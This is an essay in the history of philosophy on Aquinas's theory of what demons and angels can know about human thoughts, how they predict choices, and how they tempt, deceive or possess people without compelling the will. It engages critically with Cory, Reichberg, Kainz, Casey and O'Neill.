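Aquinas answers that there are two ways of knowing a soul. The first is to know what a soul is and how it differs from everything else. Demons are better at this because they see the soul's nature directly, whereas humans have to infer it from what the soul does. The second is to know that one has a soul, which people do by noticing their own acts. A person also knows in this way that he is thinking and what he is thinking about, even though a demon better understands what human thinking is.

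A dentist similarly knows far more than a patient about what a toothache is, but the patient is the one who knows that it hurts. The comparison only partly fits Aquinas's view, because a dentist could find the decayed tooth by looking, and a demon can't find a thought that way if the rest of Aquinas's argument is right.

In the interview *Therese Cory on Self-Awareness in Albert and Aquinas*, the philosopher Therese Cory says that for Aquinas there is a kind of "halo of self-awareness" around everything a person thinks about. People are always in some way present to themselves and to their own acts. The woman thinking about injustice doesn't need to examine her mind separately to know that she is thinking about it.

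The reply explains how someone can be an expert on minds in general and still not know what is in a particular one, but it doesn't by itself explain why a demon couldn't have both kinds of knowledge.

### Use as attention

Cory also wrote a chapter on the article in *On Evil*, *Attention, intentionality, and mind-reading in Aquinas's De malo, q. 16, a. 8* (2015), and "attention" is a good modern name for what Aquinas calls use. On this reading, a demon can see everything a person could attend to but not what the person is attending to. The wording of *On Truth* supports this reading, because Aquinas says there that thinking requires an *intentio* of the will, which turns the mind to a species it already has. He takes this from Augustine.

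Reichberg (2024), in *Toward a Thomistic Theory of Attention*, finds that Aquinas wrote a good deal about attention, drawing mainly on Augustine. For Aquinas, only limited minds need attention. God sees everything at once, but animals, humans and angels think of things piecemeal and have to select. Reichberg distinguishes attention as a limited capacity, as the activity of prioritizing some things over others, and as the result of that activity, the particular angle from which someone considers a thing. The third sense helps explain the reply about phantasms. The demon and the woman may both have the rival's face in view, but the image doesn't show the angle from which she is considering it.

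However, attention isn't always voluntary. Reichberg notes that Aquinas was interested in whether minds direct their attention freely or objects compel it. Loud noises and some memories draw people's attention involuntarily. Evagrius's monks were familiar with unwanted thoughts.

This is a problem for the claim that thoughts are hidden because they come from the will. If the insult came back to the woman before she had any choice, that thought didn't come from her will, and Aquinas has given no reason why a demon couldn't see it. He seems to allow for this in *On Evil*, where his conclusion is about "voluntary thoughts". In the *Summa* article he makes the stronger claim that whether anyone actually considers anything depends entirely on the will. That claim needs some exception, because nobody can want a thing without first having thought of it, and Aquinas accepts elsewhere in the *Summa*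 that some act of understanding must come before any act of will.

Aquinas could answer that people can usually turn their minds to something else, so even an uninvited thought continues only because the will lets it. A demon might then see the thought in its first moment, but not afterward. Evagrius and Cassian could have accepted this, since they mainly wanted to keep the demon from knowing whether the monk had taken up a suggestion, which is an act of the will.

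### Kainz and Casey on hidden angels

Angels are the strangest case, since they have no bodies and yet can keep secrets from one another. Howard Kainz argued in a 1972 book on Aquinas's angels that this part of the theory is inconsistent. Casey quotes the charge at length and tries to answer it.

Kainz starts from Aquinas's view that every angel always knows the "natural being" of every other angel, through the species God gave it, but doesn't know the other's thoughts. He concludes that an angel's natural being works much like a human body, which others can see without seeing the thoughts behind it. But Aquinas also says that an angel understands itself completely because no matter obstructs its view. If an angel's natural being is like a body, it should obstruct the angel's view of itself, and if it isn't, nothing obstructs other angels' view and they should be able to see everything.

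Casey replies that an angel's natural being doesn't hide anything. It is immaterial, so other intellects can know it, and other angels do. The will is what makes thoughts private. Humans have two barriers, the body and the will, and angels have only the will. Casey also checks Kainz's references. Kainz cites a late work, *On Separate Substances*, for the likeness between an angel's natural being and a body, but his paragraph number doesn't belong to the chapter he names, and Casey finds no support in either place. (He admits in a note that the journal's referee thought one passage leaned toward Kainz.)

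This seems enough to clear Aquinas of contradicting himself. He can consistently say that angels know what other angels are without knowing what they are doing.

Casey cites *On Truth* (*De veritate*) for the distinction between an angel's nature and its particular operations, but the passage is awkward for him. Aquinas draws the distinction there while rejecting a theory of how angels know each other. He objects that, on this theory, one angel could in no way know another's particular operations, so he evidently thought that angels should have some way of knowing them. He may have meant only that an angel knows another's operations when the other chooses to speak.

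Casey then asks why the will should be able to hide anything from a being with no senses to deceive. He answers that the will would not be free if natural causes could move it, so the angels' species, which show only the natural side of things, can't show what the will does. He admits that his account of those species does little more than restate Aquinas's premise. He also compares thoughts with future events, which angels can't know directly either. In his view, an angel could know both by nature only if it caused them, in which case it would be God.

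The comparison doesn't really work. Casey explains that angels don't know the future because future events don't yet have a nature for the angels' species to match, but a present thought already exists. Angels also know many things they didn't cause, including horses and each other. It is hard to see why God couldn't have given them species of human thoughts as well, and an angel given these would still be a creature. John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan of the next generation, held that angels can naturally know the secrets of the heart and that God refuses this knowledge to demons, according to *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*.

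### How much depends on God

Aquinas was writing for people who believed in God and had no reason to separate the theological parts of his argument from the rest, but some of the argument doesn't depend on theology. Anyone can accept the difference between what people know and what they are thinking about, and most people will agree that they can usually choose which of the things they know to think about. Theology is also not needed to show that one image can serve many thoughts, or that knowing what thinking is differs from knowing that one is thinking.

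The idea that a higher intellect can see what a lower one contains requires a ranking of minds. It doesn't strictly require God, but it is hard to think of a reason to believe it outside theology like Aquinas's.

The claim that only God can move the will from within depends on God's existence. So does Aquinas's use of the king and the official, because without a king there are no orders that bypass the official. An atheist who believes in free will could say instead that nothing outside the person moves the will. This would be enough for a version of the argument in *On Truth*. An observer who could recognize only natural things would not recognize an act of will, provided that acts of will are not natural things.

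Most modern readers will reject that last condition. If thinking and willing take place in the brain, then a thought is a state of a bodily organ, and a demon with the powers Aquinas describes could see it. Aquinas would have found it hard to disagree, since he thinks an angel can know what is passing in an animal's imagination because imagination is a state of a bodily organ.

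## Aquinas on what demons can infer and predict

A demon can't see a thought, but it can see how the thought affects the body. Aquinas says that a thought stirs a passion and the passion changes the body, so an observer who notices the change can reason back toward the thought. When the woman who met her old rival turns red, a stranger can tell that she is upset, and someone who knows about the insult can guess why.

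In *On Evil*, Aquinas ranks observers by how faint a sign they can detect. A strong passion shows outwardly, and even rather dull people notice it. He quotes Aristotle's remark that people turn pale with fear and blush with shame. A milder passion may not show on the face, but a skilled doctor can detect it from a change in the pulse. Demons perceive both outward and inward changes better than any human being, so Aquinas considers it certain that they learn some thoughts this way. He says that when they know a thought better than another person would, it is only because they see signs that are better hidden.

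This argument is better than Augustine's guess about faint traces because it comes with an example. The pulse is a bodily change that most people miss but a trained person can detect. The example doesn't prove that there are other changes doctors can't detect, but it would be surprising if doctors had already found them all.

An objector points out that demons don't get their knowledge from the senses. Aquinas replies that they perceive bodily effects through their inborn species, and can then surmise things beyond their natural knowledge. For example, a spirit that sees a man raise the dead may surmise that the man is God.

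"Surmise" is a safer word here than "infer", since Aquinas thinks demons don't reason step by step. A demon would presumably see at once everything that could have turned the woman's face red. But it might still not know which one did, and then it could only make a probable judgment.

### One flush, several causes

Another objector in *On Evil* argues that bodily signs are useless as evidence of thoughts, because the same sign goes with different states. A red face can come from anger or shame. Since demons evidently know some thoughts, he concludes that they must see those thoughts directly.

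In a one-sentence reply, Aquinas grants that a general kind of sign can go with many things, but says that particular signs differ in ways that demons perceive better than people do. He gives no example, but perhaps an angry flush spreads differently from an ashamed one or comes with a different pulse. A demon could also combine the flush with other evidence, such as the arrival of the woman's old rival just beforehand.

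About a decade earlier, in *On Truth*, Aquinas had been more cautious. He says there that bodily changes reveal a thought only in a general way, because many different thoughts can make a person joyful or sorrowful in the same way. He also rejects an objector's claim that every thought leaves a trace on the body, because bodily agitation follows practical thinking but not all knowledge. He borrows Aristotle's comparison of purely speculative thinking to looking at something in a picture. Someone working through a geometry proof may therefore feel no passion that could reveal the thought.

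The two texts mostly agree, because they deal with different steps of the inference. The reply in *On Evil* is about inferring the passion from the sign, and the warning in *On Truth* is mainly about inferring the thought from the passion. A demon might be quite sure that the woman is angry and not ashamed, but still be unsure whether she is thinking about the insult, the man's nerve in turning up, or her own failure to answer him at the time. The texts would conflict only if the finer differences extended to thoughts, so that anger about an insult reddened the face differently from anger about a theft, and Aquinas never says that they do.

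*On Truth* and *De malo* differ on speculative thought, though perhaps only in emphasis. In *On Truth*, Aquinas claims that some thoughts produce no bodily agitation. He doesn't repeat this in *De malo*, where the Latin says that signs are most evident (*maxime manifestum*) when a thought leads to a passion, which leaves room for signs of other thoughts. He also holds that all human thinking uses images in a bodily organ, so it is hard to believe that any thought leaves the body entirely unaffected. The claim in *On Truth* is easier to defend if it means only that thoughts such as a geometer's don't make the heart race.

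*On Truth* mentions a second indirect way of learning about thoughts, which doesn't involve the body. People gain or lose merit before God by what they think, and Aquinas says that angels can notice this change. Again they learn only something general, since many thoughts earn or lose merit in the same way. But if demons could notice it too, they could find out whether a monk had consented to a temptation, which Evagrius thought they had to guess. Aquinas may have thought that merit, which depends on grace, was outside demons' natural knowledge. He doesn't mention this second way in his main answer in either of the later works.

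### Three kinds of future outcome

In Aquinas's account, a demon that has recognized the woman's anger still can't see directly what she will do about it. Only God can know a future event in itself, because the event doesn't exist yet. Aquinas compares God to someone on a height who sees everyone on the road below at once, and creatures to a traveler on the road who sees only the people in front or close by.

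Creatures can know the future only through its causes, and Aquinas points out that this is knowledge of the present. Knowing that a patient will recover, for example, means knowing how strongly the patient's condition now tends toward recovery. How much anyone can foresee therefore depends on the kind of cause, and Aquinas distinguishes three kinds.

Some causes produce their effects necessarily. *Of The Angel's Knowledge Of Material Things*, a part of the *Summa*, gives the example of the sun rising tomorrow. Humans can be certain of such effects, and *On Evil* adds that demons are more certain still because they know natural causes better.

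Other causes usually produce their effects, but something can prevent them. A doctor's prognosis relies on causes of this kind, and it is surer the better the doctor understands the illness. Demons understand causes better than any doctor, but their knowledge of such outcomes is still conjectural.

Finally, some causes could equally well produce an effect or not. A demon can't know in advance which will happen, only that one or the other will. (An English translation of *On Evil* drops the word "not" from this passage and so seems to say that demons do know such outcomes, but the Latin is clear.) A demon can thus be sure that the woman will either speak or stay silent, but anyone could know that.

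Aquinas's examples of things that are hard to foresee vary between works. In *On Truth* they are chiefly free choices, and in the *Summa* article they are chance events, which he says are "quite unknown" beforehand. In *On Evil* he illustrates chance with a man who digs a grave and finds treasure. The man had a reason to dig there, and somebody else had a reason to bury the treasure, but nothing caused the two to coincide.

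"Quite unknown" seems too strong for this case. A demon that knew where the treasure was and saw the man start digging above it could surely predict what he would find. Aquinas might have agreed, since he says in *On Evil* that an intellect can grasp as one thing what happens by accident as far as nature is concerned.

An objector in *On Evil* argues that demons can foresee every event, because every event comes from a set of causes that nothing has blocked and is therefore necessary. Aquinas replies with a story of a kind Aristotle had used. If a man eats salty food, he will be thirsty and want a drink. If he wants a drink, he will leave his house at night, and if he leaves, he will die. He is eating salty food now, so his death seems already settled.

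Aquinas denies that causes always necessitate their effects. A sufficient cause can still fail, as when someone pours water on burning wood, and some things happen by coincidence. In a later reply he adds that bodily conditions can arouse the will, but the will keeps the power to act or not, so a man made thirsty by salty food can still stay at home. A demon who knew about the salt could foresee the thirst with some confidence, but would have to guess whether the man would go out.

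### Habits and long experience

A free choice could go either way, but people's inclinations are seldom evenly balanced. In *On Truth*, Aquinas says that no one can predict what an undetermined cause will do from the cause alone, but an observer who also considers what inclines it one way can make a reasonable conjecture. Human choices, he says, are inclined by habits and temperaments. *Contra Gentiles*, which Aquinas wrote before the *Summa*, gives the example of bilious people, who are prone to anger. If the woman has a bilious temperament and has usually answered back, a demon has good reason to expect her to speak.

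Demons also have a great deal of experience. Isidore of Seville listed three sources of their knowledge, and Aquinas explains in *On Evil* what they learn from each. The subtlety of their nature lets them foresee the effects of natural causes. Higher spirits reveal some things to them that they couldn't have found out for themselves. They learn much from experience about free human acts, which they can't work out from natural causes.

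An objector then claims that experience should be enough to predict everything. Ecclesiastes says there is nothing new under the sun, and demons have been watching since the beginning, so they have already seen something like whatever a person is about to do.

Aquinas answers that the past resembles the future only in some respects, and that one future event may resemble several past events in different ways. The woman may resemble one person in her temper, another in her habit of patience and a third in how badly her rival treated her. If the first spoke up and the other two kept quiet, a demon would have to decide which resemblance mattered most. Modern forecasters have the same difficulty, which they call the reference class problem. More cases help, but forecasters still have to choose which ones to use.

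Aquinas says that some of the demons' predictions come true because the demons are announcing what they themselves are about to do. Following Augustine, he says that others fail because God intervenes or because the demons are lying. He doesn't add that people change their minds, which is a little odd. Perhaps he thought that a demon who believed only that the woman would probably speak had made no real mistake if she kept quiet.

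### Astrologers and crowds

Medieval astrologers claimed to predict human actions from the stars, and Aquinas accepted that they were often right. This left him open to the objection that the stars must control human choices, since astrologers foretold the outcome of wars, which depend on those choices.

In *Whether the heavenly bodies are the cause of human actions?*, Aquinas replies that the stars affect human bodies, and through them the passions, but don't act directly on the intellect or the will. Because most people follow their passions and few are wise enough to resist, he thinks astrologers can make true predictions in most cases, especially general ones. They can't reliably predict particular cases, because any given person may resist. He quotes the astrologers' own saying that "the wise man is stronger than the stars". In *Contra Gentiles* he cites another of their maxims, that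 an astronomer should speak in general and not in detail.

Aquinas adds in *Whether divination by the stars is unlawful?* that astrologers do best with public events that depend on the multitude. He also attributes their success to demons, who interfere to draw people into superstition. He permits predictions of rain or drought from the stars, but condemns anyone who claims to know future human actions with certainty. According to *Of Superstition In Divinations*, foretelling what happens necessarily or usually is not divination, but claiming to know other future events without a revelation usurps what belongs to God. Rutkin, in *Is Astrology a Type of Divination?*, finds that Aquinas's treatment of the subject was extremely influential for many centuries.

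The first explanation works nearly as well without the stars. If most people act on their anger or fear, someone who predicts quarrels will often be right, whatever he believes the stars show. Aquinas doesn't count successful predictions, so it isn't clear how often the astrologers were right, but his point about crowds and individuals doesn't depend on their record.

Suppose that 100 people have each just been insulted and are angry, and that experience shows that about 80 percent of such people retaliate. An observer who predicts 80 retaliations will probably be close. If each person decides independently, with the same 80 percent chance of retaliating, the total will be between 72 and 88 more than 95 percent of the time. The observer's best guess about any one person is that they will retaliate, but that guess will be wrong for about 20 of the 100, and the observer can't tell which 20.

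Suppose the observer also knows something about people's habits. Of the 100 people, 20 have a settled habit of patience. Only 4 of these retaliate, while 76 of the other 80 do, so 80 people still retaliate in total. Without seeing anyone's thoughts, the observer can now predict restraint from the patient people and retaliation from everyone else, and make 8 mistakes instead of 20.

On Aquinas's view, a demon could keep reducing its mistakes in this way but could never be sure of making none. He doesn't say how many mistakes must remain. A demon that was wrong about one person in a thousand would fit his theory as well as one that was wrong about one in five. On his theory, people's choices could therefore be free even if they were easy to predict.

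The calculation also assumes that people decide separately. If all 100 are in the same square and wait to see what the first person does, the number who retaliate might be close to 0 or close to 100. The crowd would then be no easier to predict than one person. Wars may be more like this than like 100 separate quarrels, so they are perhaps not the best example of what Aquinas had in mind.

### Temptation as a test

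A demon can find out what people are like by testing them. In *Whether to tempt is proper to the devil?*, Aquinas says that to tempt someone is, properly speaking, to test them, and that the immediate purpose of any test is to learn something. The tester's further purpose might be to promote a man or to ruin him after testing his knowledge or virtue, but the devil always tests people to harm them. *Of The Temptation Of God* adds that people test one another by words as well as by deeds, for instance by asking a question to find out whether the other person knows the answer.

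This definition lets Aquinas deal with the objection that temptation is a sign of ignorance, and that demons already know what goes on among humans. He replies that they know what happens outwardly, but only God knows the inward disposition that makes a person more prone to one vice than to another. The devil tempts people to discover this disposition, so that he can then tempt them to the vice to which they are most prone. The first temptation is partly an experiment, and its result guides the next. (How demons make a temptation attractive is a separate question, which Aquinas answers from his account of the imagination and the passions.)

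Aquinas describes the same practice in *And Lead Us Not into Temptation*, part of his commentary on the Lord's Prayer. The devil, like a good general besieging a fortress, looks for the weak places and attacks there. If people have overcome bodily desires, he may tempt them to anger or pride instead. God also tests people, as he tested Abraham and Job, but he already knows their virtue and tests them so that others will see it and follow their example.

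A test can also make bodily signs easier to interpret. If the woman blushes while she is alone, a demon may not know whether she is angry or ashamed. If it has just reminded her of the insult and she reddens immediately, anger is more likely, though she may be ashamed that she never answered. The demon at least knows what she is reacting to, just as Cassian's burglars knew that the sounds they heard came from the sand they had thrown.

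It is less clear why demons would need such tests, since Aquinas says in *On Evil* that they know people's habits better than their thoughts. A vice is a habit, so it seems that a demon could see someone's vices directly.

The objection that prompted this remark relies on a story from Augustine, in which a philosopher appeared to a man in a dream and answered a question that had troubled him. A demon had apparently arranged the dream, so the objector concludes that demons know what is stored in people's memories. Aquinas doesn't think the story shows this, because the demon might have known the answer itself or learned from outward signs that the philosopher knew it, or a good angel might have been responsible. He is right not to build much on the story. Still, his own theory says that demons can see the species in a human intellect, so he hardly needed another explanation of how the demon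 could have found out what the philosopher knew.

Perhaps a demon can see people's habits but still has to find out how they will use them. The woman may have both a quick temper and a habit of patience, and a demon that saw both might not know which would prevail when she met her rival, so a test would give it some evidence. This plausibly explains why a well-informed demon would still experiment, but it doesn't quite match the *Summa*, where Aquinas says that God alone knows the disposition itself. He wrote the reply in *On Evil* a few years later and may have changed his mind. Even if demons can see habits, a test shows only how she reacted on one occasion, and she may react differently the next time.

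## Aquinas on how demons tempt and deceive

Aquinas describes four ways a demon can use a person's weak point once it has found it. In the earlier example of the woman who met her old rival, a demon could put objects or signs in front of her senses, stir up images in her imagination, rouse passions in her sensitive appetite, or arrange the images so that her intellect draws a particular conclusion. Each works through her body or something her body perceives, so none acts on her will directly.

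In *On Evil*, Aquinas says that a demon can act as a persuader, by presenting something as good, or as a disposer, by changing a person's body so that anger or lust comes more easily. People are readier to consent once such a passion has started.

### Objects, signs and the senses

Humans can tempt people in some of the same ways demons do. *Of The Cause Of Sin, As Regards The Devil*, a question in the *Summa*, describes how outside things attract the will. Food makes a man want to eat just by being there, but a demon or another person may also offer it to him or convince him that it would be good to have.

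Aquinas's examples of open persuasion are the serpent in Eden and the devil who appeared to Christ in the desert. He thinks demons must usually tempt people invisibly, because otherwise nobody would sin at a demon's prompting unless a demon had appeared and spoken to them.

A demon can also interfere with the senses. *The Action Of The Angels On Man*, which covers good and bad angels together, gives the example of a sick man whose tongue is full of bile, so that everything tastes bitter to him. He is mistaken about the taste even though nothing is wrong with the food or his reasoning. Aquinas thinks angels can move the spirits and humors to produce effects like this. He adds in *On Evil* that people see and hear more sharply when the spirits in their sense organs are plentiful and pure. By changing these spirits, a demon could presumably make a face clearer or a warning harder to hear.

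### The golden mountain

It is harder to see how a being without a body could put a picture into someone's imagination. Aquinas starts from the general rule that a spirit can move bodies from place to place but can't give matter a new form. To produce a striking physical effect, a demon therefore has to bring together natural ingredients that can cause it. The imagination has a bodily organ, so the same rule applies there.

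He then borrows Aristotle's explanation of dreams. The senses leave impressions, which remain in the spirits after the object has gone. When an animal sleeps, much of its blood sinks to the place where sensation begins and carries the impressions with it. There they act as the object would, so the sleeper seems to see something. Aquinas says this can also happen to people who are awake. It happens to the mad when their humors are disturbed, and to anyone who deliberately pictures something they remember. Since illness and a person's own will can both move the spirits and humors in this way, he sees no reason why a demon couldn't.

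In *On Evil*, Aquinas reaches the same view by elimination. Augustine had wondered whether a soul that sees a vision with a spirit's help notices images already in it, receives new ones, or looks at images in the spirit itself. Aquinas rejects the third option because the human imagination can't perceive anything purely spiritual, and the second because of the rule about matter. He concludes that the images were already in the soul.

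One objection is that a demon limited to old images could never show anyone anything new, although Augustine says that demons show people unfamiliar things. Aquinas replies by distinguishing images that are new only as a whole from images whose parts are also new. A man who has seen gold and mountains can imagine a golden mountain, which is new only as a whole. A demon can produce such combinations, but it can't make a person born blind imagine colors or a person born deaf imagine sounds, because their memories don't contain the parts. Aquinas compares stored impressions to seeds hidden in the sense organs, and says the demon knows what can grow from them.

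This limit protects most people very little. An adult with ordinary senses has stored a vast number of faces, voices and places, and a tempter would seldom need anything else. A demon could show the woman her rival telling the story of the insult to a laughing crowd, even if he never did so, using only his face, his voice and some crowd she had once seen. But because a demon has to build its temptations from each person's own past, it couldn't use the same temptation on everyone.

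Another objection is that moving an image to the right organ shouldn't be enough to make someone imagine it, since people store many images they aren't attending to. Imagining one also requires turning toward it, which is an act of appetite. If a demon could control that, the objector says, it could force people to sin.

Aquinas answers that a bodily change can make the sensitive appetite fix on something, because that appetite has a bodily organ, but can only dispose the will. In the Latin text of *De malo*, he then states that demons can move the sensitive appetite in this way. The English translation omits this clause.

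A demon can call up the scene of the insult and fix the woman's lower appetite on it before she has decided anything, but it can't make her decide to think about it. The demon would still have to watch her for signs of whether she kept thinking about it.

(An objector also worries that moving things about inside an organ ought to hurt. Aquinas says that it doesn't, because the demon moves the fluids and doesn't cut the organ.)

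### The lover and the faint likeness

Aquinas explains the passions by the same physiology. Particular movements of the heart and the vital spirits go with particular passions, so a demon that can move the spirits can help start a passion.

*Of The Cause Of Sin, As Regards The Devil* describes two ways an aroused passion then changes how images affect the person. First, the person notices an image more easily. Aquinas takes his example from Aristotle, who says that even a slight likeness makes lovers think of the person they love. In the original passage, Aristotle also gives the example of a coward, who on equally little evidence thinks he sees his enemies coming, and adds that the stronger the emotion, the less resemblance it takes.

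The second effect is on judgment. To someone in the grip of a passion, Aquinas writes, "whatever the passion inclines him to, seems good."

Each effect strengthens the other. Suppose the woman is already angry, and a stranger who walks like her rival crosses the road. She thinks of the rival and remembers the insult, which makes her angrier. A cutting remark she would normally find cruel now seems deserved, and as she rehearses it she pictures his face again. Aquinas explicitly describes only how passion acts on images and judgments. But in his psychology the sensitive appetite responds to what the imagination presents as harmful or desirable, so images must also affect passion. Once begun, the process could continue for some time without the demon's help.

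She could try to stop it by thinking about something else, but Aquinas observes in *Of The Cause Of Sin, On The Part Of The Sensitive Appetite* that people in a passion don't easily turn their imagination away from its object. He also thinks the soul has limited attention, so when one power works hard, the others slacken. Strong anger thus leaves less attention for the reasoning that might calm it.

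This still doesn't explain how a person can do what she knows to be wrong. Socrates held that nobody does, and that wrongdoing is a form of ignorance. Aquinas partly agrees, because he thinks the will chooses only what appears good in some way. But he also thinks, from experience, that people often act against what they know. On his account, an angry person may know that an act is wrong without using that knowledge at the time.

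Following Aristotle, he says that such a person has two general principles available, in his example that no fornication is lawful and that pleasure is to be pursued. Passion stops the person from drawing the conclusion that follows from the first, so they reason from the second. The woman may likewise believe both that people shouldn't humiliate each other in public and that insults deserve an answer. She applies the first belief when she is calm and the second when she is angry. She needn't have lost her judgment altogether or forgotten anything.

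She might even say aloud that she ought to keep quiet, and still speak. Aquinas compares people in this state to a drunk who says profound things he is in no condition to judge. They correctly say that they should not do something, but inwardly they think they must.

### Doubts nobody can resolve, and truths that win belief

Aquinas says in *On Evil* that, besides species, understanding requires a light by which people judge what they have grasped. Good angels can strengthen this light, as a stronger power helps a weaker one. Demons have the same nature and could strengthen it too, but they don't want to, because the better people understand, the better they can guard against deception.

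Demons therefore change the material that people judge, but leave their judgment as weak as it was. They can't put species into a human intellect, but the intellect works from phantasms, or images, which demons can arrange. A good angel might arrange images so that a person sees some truth in them, while a demon arranges them so that the person becomes proud, for instance, or falls into a doubt that he doesn't know how to resolve, "and then into error."

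Aquinas gives no example of such a doubt, but a demon might cause one by reminding a grieving man of all his unanswered prayers and none that he thought God had answered. Every memory could be accurate, but the selection would mislead him. The man couldn't explain why God had ignored him, and might conclude that nobody had been listening.

Aquinas doesn't fully explain how doubt leads to error. A man who can't answer a question could leave it open. In an earlier article of the same work, Aquinas says that only a proof compels the intellect to agree, and only if the person sees how it follows from first principles. Merely probable matters leave the intellect free to agree or not. So an unresolved doubt can't force anyone into a false belief, and something else, such as grief or anger, must lead him to it. That would give a demon a reason to work on the passions and the images together.

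Demons also deceive people by telling them true things. In *The Cause of Prophecy*, another question in the *Summa*, Aquinas says that prophets inspired by demons sometimes foretell the truth. Demons naturally know many things far beyond human knowledge, and can reveal them in visions or audible speech. He argues that no teaching could be wholly false, just as nothing that exists could be wholly bad. A false teaching needs some truth to make the rest acceptable, because "the intellect is led to falsehood by the appearances of truth," as the will is led to evil by apparent goods. He quotes a commentary on Matthew, attributed to the Greek preacher John Chrysostom, according to which the devil uses the occasional truth to recommend his lie.

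This is more worrying than ordinary lying because checking is a poor defense against it. People can check some of what a diviner tells them, such as where a lost ring is, and a demon that knew the answer would lose nothing by giving it. People will naturally trust the diviner more if he is right, and they then have to decide whether to believe him about what they can't check.

Aquinas takes from Deuteronomy the test that if a prophet's prediction fails, it didn't come from God. But a successful prediction might have come from God or from a well-informed demon, and a patient demon could pass the test for a long time. Aquinas also doesn't think listeners can reject everything a bad prophet says, because he believes God sometimes spoke through the demons' own prophets, including Balaam, the diviner in the Book of Numbers. He suggests that people are more likely to believe a truth when even its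 adversaries testify to it.

In *The Action Of The Angels On Man*, Aquinas says that when a good angel shows someone images without explaining them and the person misunderstands, the person's limited intellect is to blame. He notes that Christ also told parables without explaining them and wasn't a deceiver. This complicates the question of who is responsible for a deception, because a demon could show the same images and hope for the misunderstanding. The two cases would differ only in intention, which the person seeing the images has no direct way of knowing.

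### Why nothing on offer compels the will

Aquinas thinks that none of these methods can move the will by necessity, partly because only God and the will itself can act inside it. He compares an act of will to fire's natural tendency to rise, which comes from its lightness and from whatever made it light. In the same way, the will's inclination comes from the will and from God, who created it. A demon therefore has to work from outside, either by making something seem good or by rousing a passion. Demons "put thoughts" into people in one of these two ways, he explains, and Bede's word "kindle" describes this better than "put."

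The other part concerns what the will wants. In *Of The Manner In Which The Will Is Moved*, Aquinas says that goodness moves the will as color moves sight. Anyone who looks at color sees it, but if only part of a thing were colored, a person could look at the uncolored part and not see the thing. Similarly, the will can't reject complete happiness, because only complete happiness is good from every point of view. Everything else lacks something, so a person can consider what it lacks and reject it. People can also decline to think about a thing, even happiness.

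The cutting remark the woman has in mind is satisfying, but it is also unkind and may start a quarrel. Aquinas thinks that as long as she can see both sides of it, no one can make her choose it by showing her only the attractive side. In *On Evil* he goes further and argues that the will doesn't have to choose even God in this life. He holds that God is necessary for human happiness, but that people don't yet see God's essence and so don't see the connection clearly. Aquinas concludes that no persuasion can compel the will.

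This argument has a gap. Aquinas considers it obvious that people can be happy without whatever particular good a tempter might offer. That may be obvious to a calm observer, but plenty of lovers have been convinced that they could never be happy without one particular person. In *De malo*, Aquinas says that the will necessarily wants whatever a person considers indispensable to happiness. On that wording, the thing only has to seem indispensable, and he has already said that passion can make things seem better than they are. If a demon could make the beloved seem indispensable, the demon could apparently move the lover's will by necessity.

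Aquinas says that passion affects people in one of two ways. Sometimes it takes away the use of reason completely, as when someone goes mad with anger or love. Such a person follows the impulse as an animal would, and performs no act of will. In other cases some reason remains, and the person can still judge the thing differently from how the passion presents it. A lover who truly couldn't consider life without the beloved would be in the first state. If he could consider it, however reluctantly, he would be in the second. Passion would not move the will by necessity in either state.

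This saves the principle, but it also means that no case could count against it. Whenever a demon's influence becomes irresistible, Aquinas will say that it has stopped being an influence on the will. He also leaves no room for a person who reasons clearly about everything except one fixed conviction that she can't question. She hasn't lost the use of reason as a madman has, but it isn't clear that she is free on that subject.

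### Possession and permission

Possession is the extreme case. In *Whether the devil can induce man to sin of necessity?*, Aquinas accepts that a demon can compel a possessed man to commit an act of a sinful kind, such as killing someone. The demon disturbs the man's imagination and sensitive appetite until he can't use his reason at all, and without reason he can't resist.

But then the killing the demon causes isn't the man's sin, because sin requires an act of will, and a man without the use of reason can't make one. If the demon leaves some of his reason free, it can tempt him to sin, but it can't be sure of success.

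Aquinas says in *On Evil* that the imagination takes likenesses for the things themselves unless another power corrects it. For example, one object touched with two fingers can feel like two until the person looks. In sleep the senses are shut and reason can't act, so nothing corrects the images, and the dreamer takes them for real events. He thinks the possessed, who have lost the use of reason, are in much the same condition while awake.

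Aquinas's account of possession stays close to that of Cassian's abbot, who had compared it to the effects of wine or fever. O'Neill (2016), in *Augustine and Aquinas on Demonic Possession*, observes that Aquinas insisted, against Augustine, that demons have no bodies, but doesn't use this to explain their attacks. Everything they do to a possessed person happens in the person's body. O'Neill concludes that the cause need not, on the face of it, be immaterial. This seems right about the mechanism, since a being with a body of air could presumably stir the humors too, and Aquinas says that illness and drink do.

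Possession is a poor tool for a demon that wants people to sin. According to Aquinas, in *On the Wickedness of Demons*, the devil always tempts people in order to harm them by driving them to sin. A demon that used its full power would fail, because the victim would be innocent. It would do better to leave her just enough reason to be guilty, so that she has as little as possible to resist with. Aquinas doesn't draw this conclusion, though it follows fairly directly from what he says. It makes ordinary temptation more dangerous than possession in the respect he cares about most.

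A demon might also hold back because God doesn't allow it to go further. An objector in *On Evil* says that if demons could disturb people's mental images, they could prevent all knowledge of the truth. Aquinas agrees that demons have the natural power to block human understanding completely, and says they do so in the possessed, but God doesn't always let them.

Aquinas therefore puts different kinds of limits on demons. By nature, a demon can't move a will from within, put species into an intellect, or give a person born blind an image of red. These limits would hold even if God never restrained demons. But a demon does have the power to shut down a sane person's mind, and God's prohibition may be all that prevents it. Demons could also do some things that they don't care to do, such as enlightening people. Aquinas mentions that they could speed up or slow down someone's digestion, but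 says this has little to do with what they want.

In *On the Wickedness of Demons*, Aquinas says that demons attack people out of malice and envy, but that God governs the attacks he permits and can turn evil to good use. This will reassure a believer who trusts God to set sensible limits. Without that trust, the theory offers much less protection than it seems to. A demon still couldn't control the will directly, but the will depends on reason, reason depends on images, and a demon can wreck the images. It could therefore leave a person unable to choose at all, even though its nature prevents it from making her choose.

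### Freedom and blame

Most temptation falls well short of possession, and in those cases Aquinas holds people responsible for giving in. He argues this partly from the biblical Letter of James, which tells people to resist the devil, who will then run away. Aquinas says this advice would be pointless if people couldn't resist. His argument shows at most that people can generally resist, not that every tempted person could have resisted every temptation.

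Aquinas's own psychology makes the stronger claim hard to defend. He says that reason can drive a passion away by turning to other thoughts, so long as the passion hasn't overwhelmed it, but also that passion makes it hard to turn to other thoughts. In the article on necessity he writes that whether reason resists isn't in the devil's power, but a demon that can strengthen a passion can at least make resistance harder. Aquinas would reply that resistance is still possible, and that people do sometimes overcome very strong feelings. This is true, but those people may have had weaker feelings or better habits than the ones who gave in.

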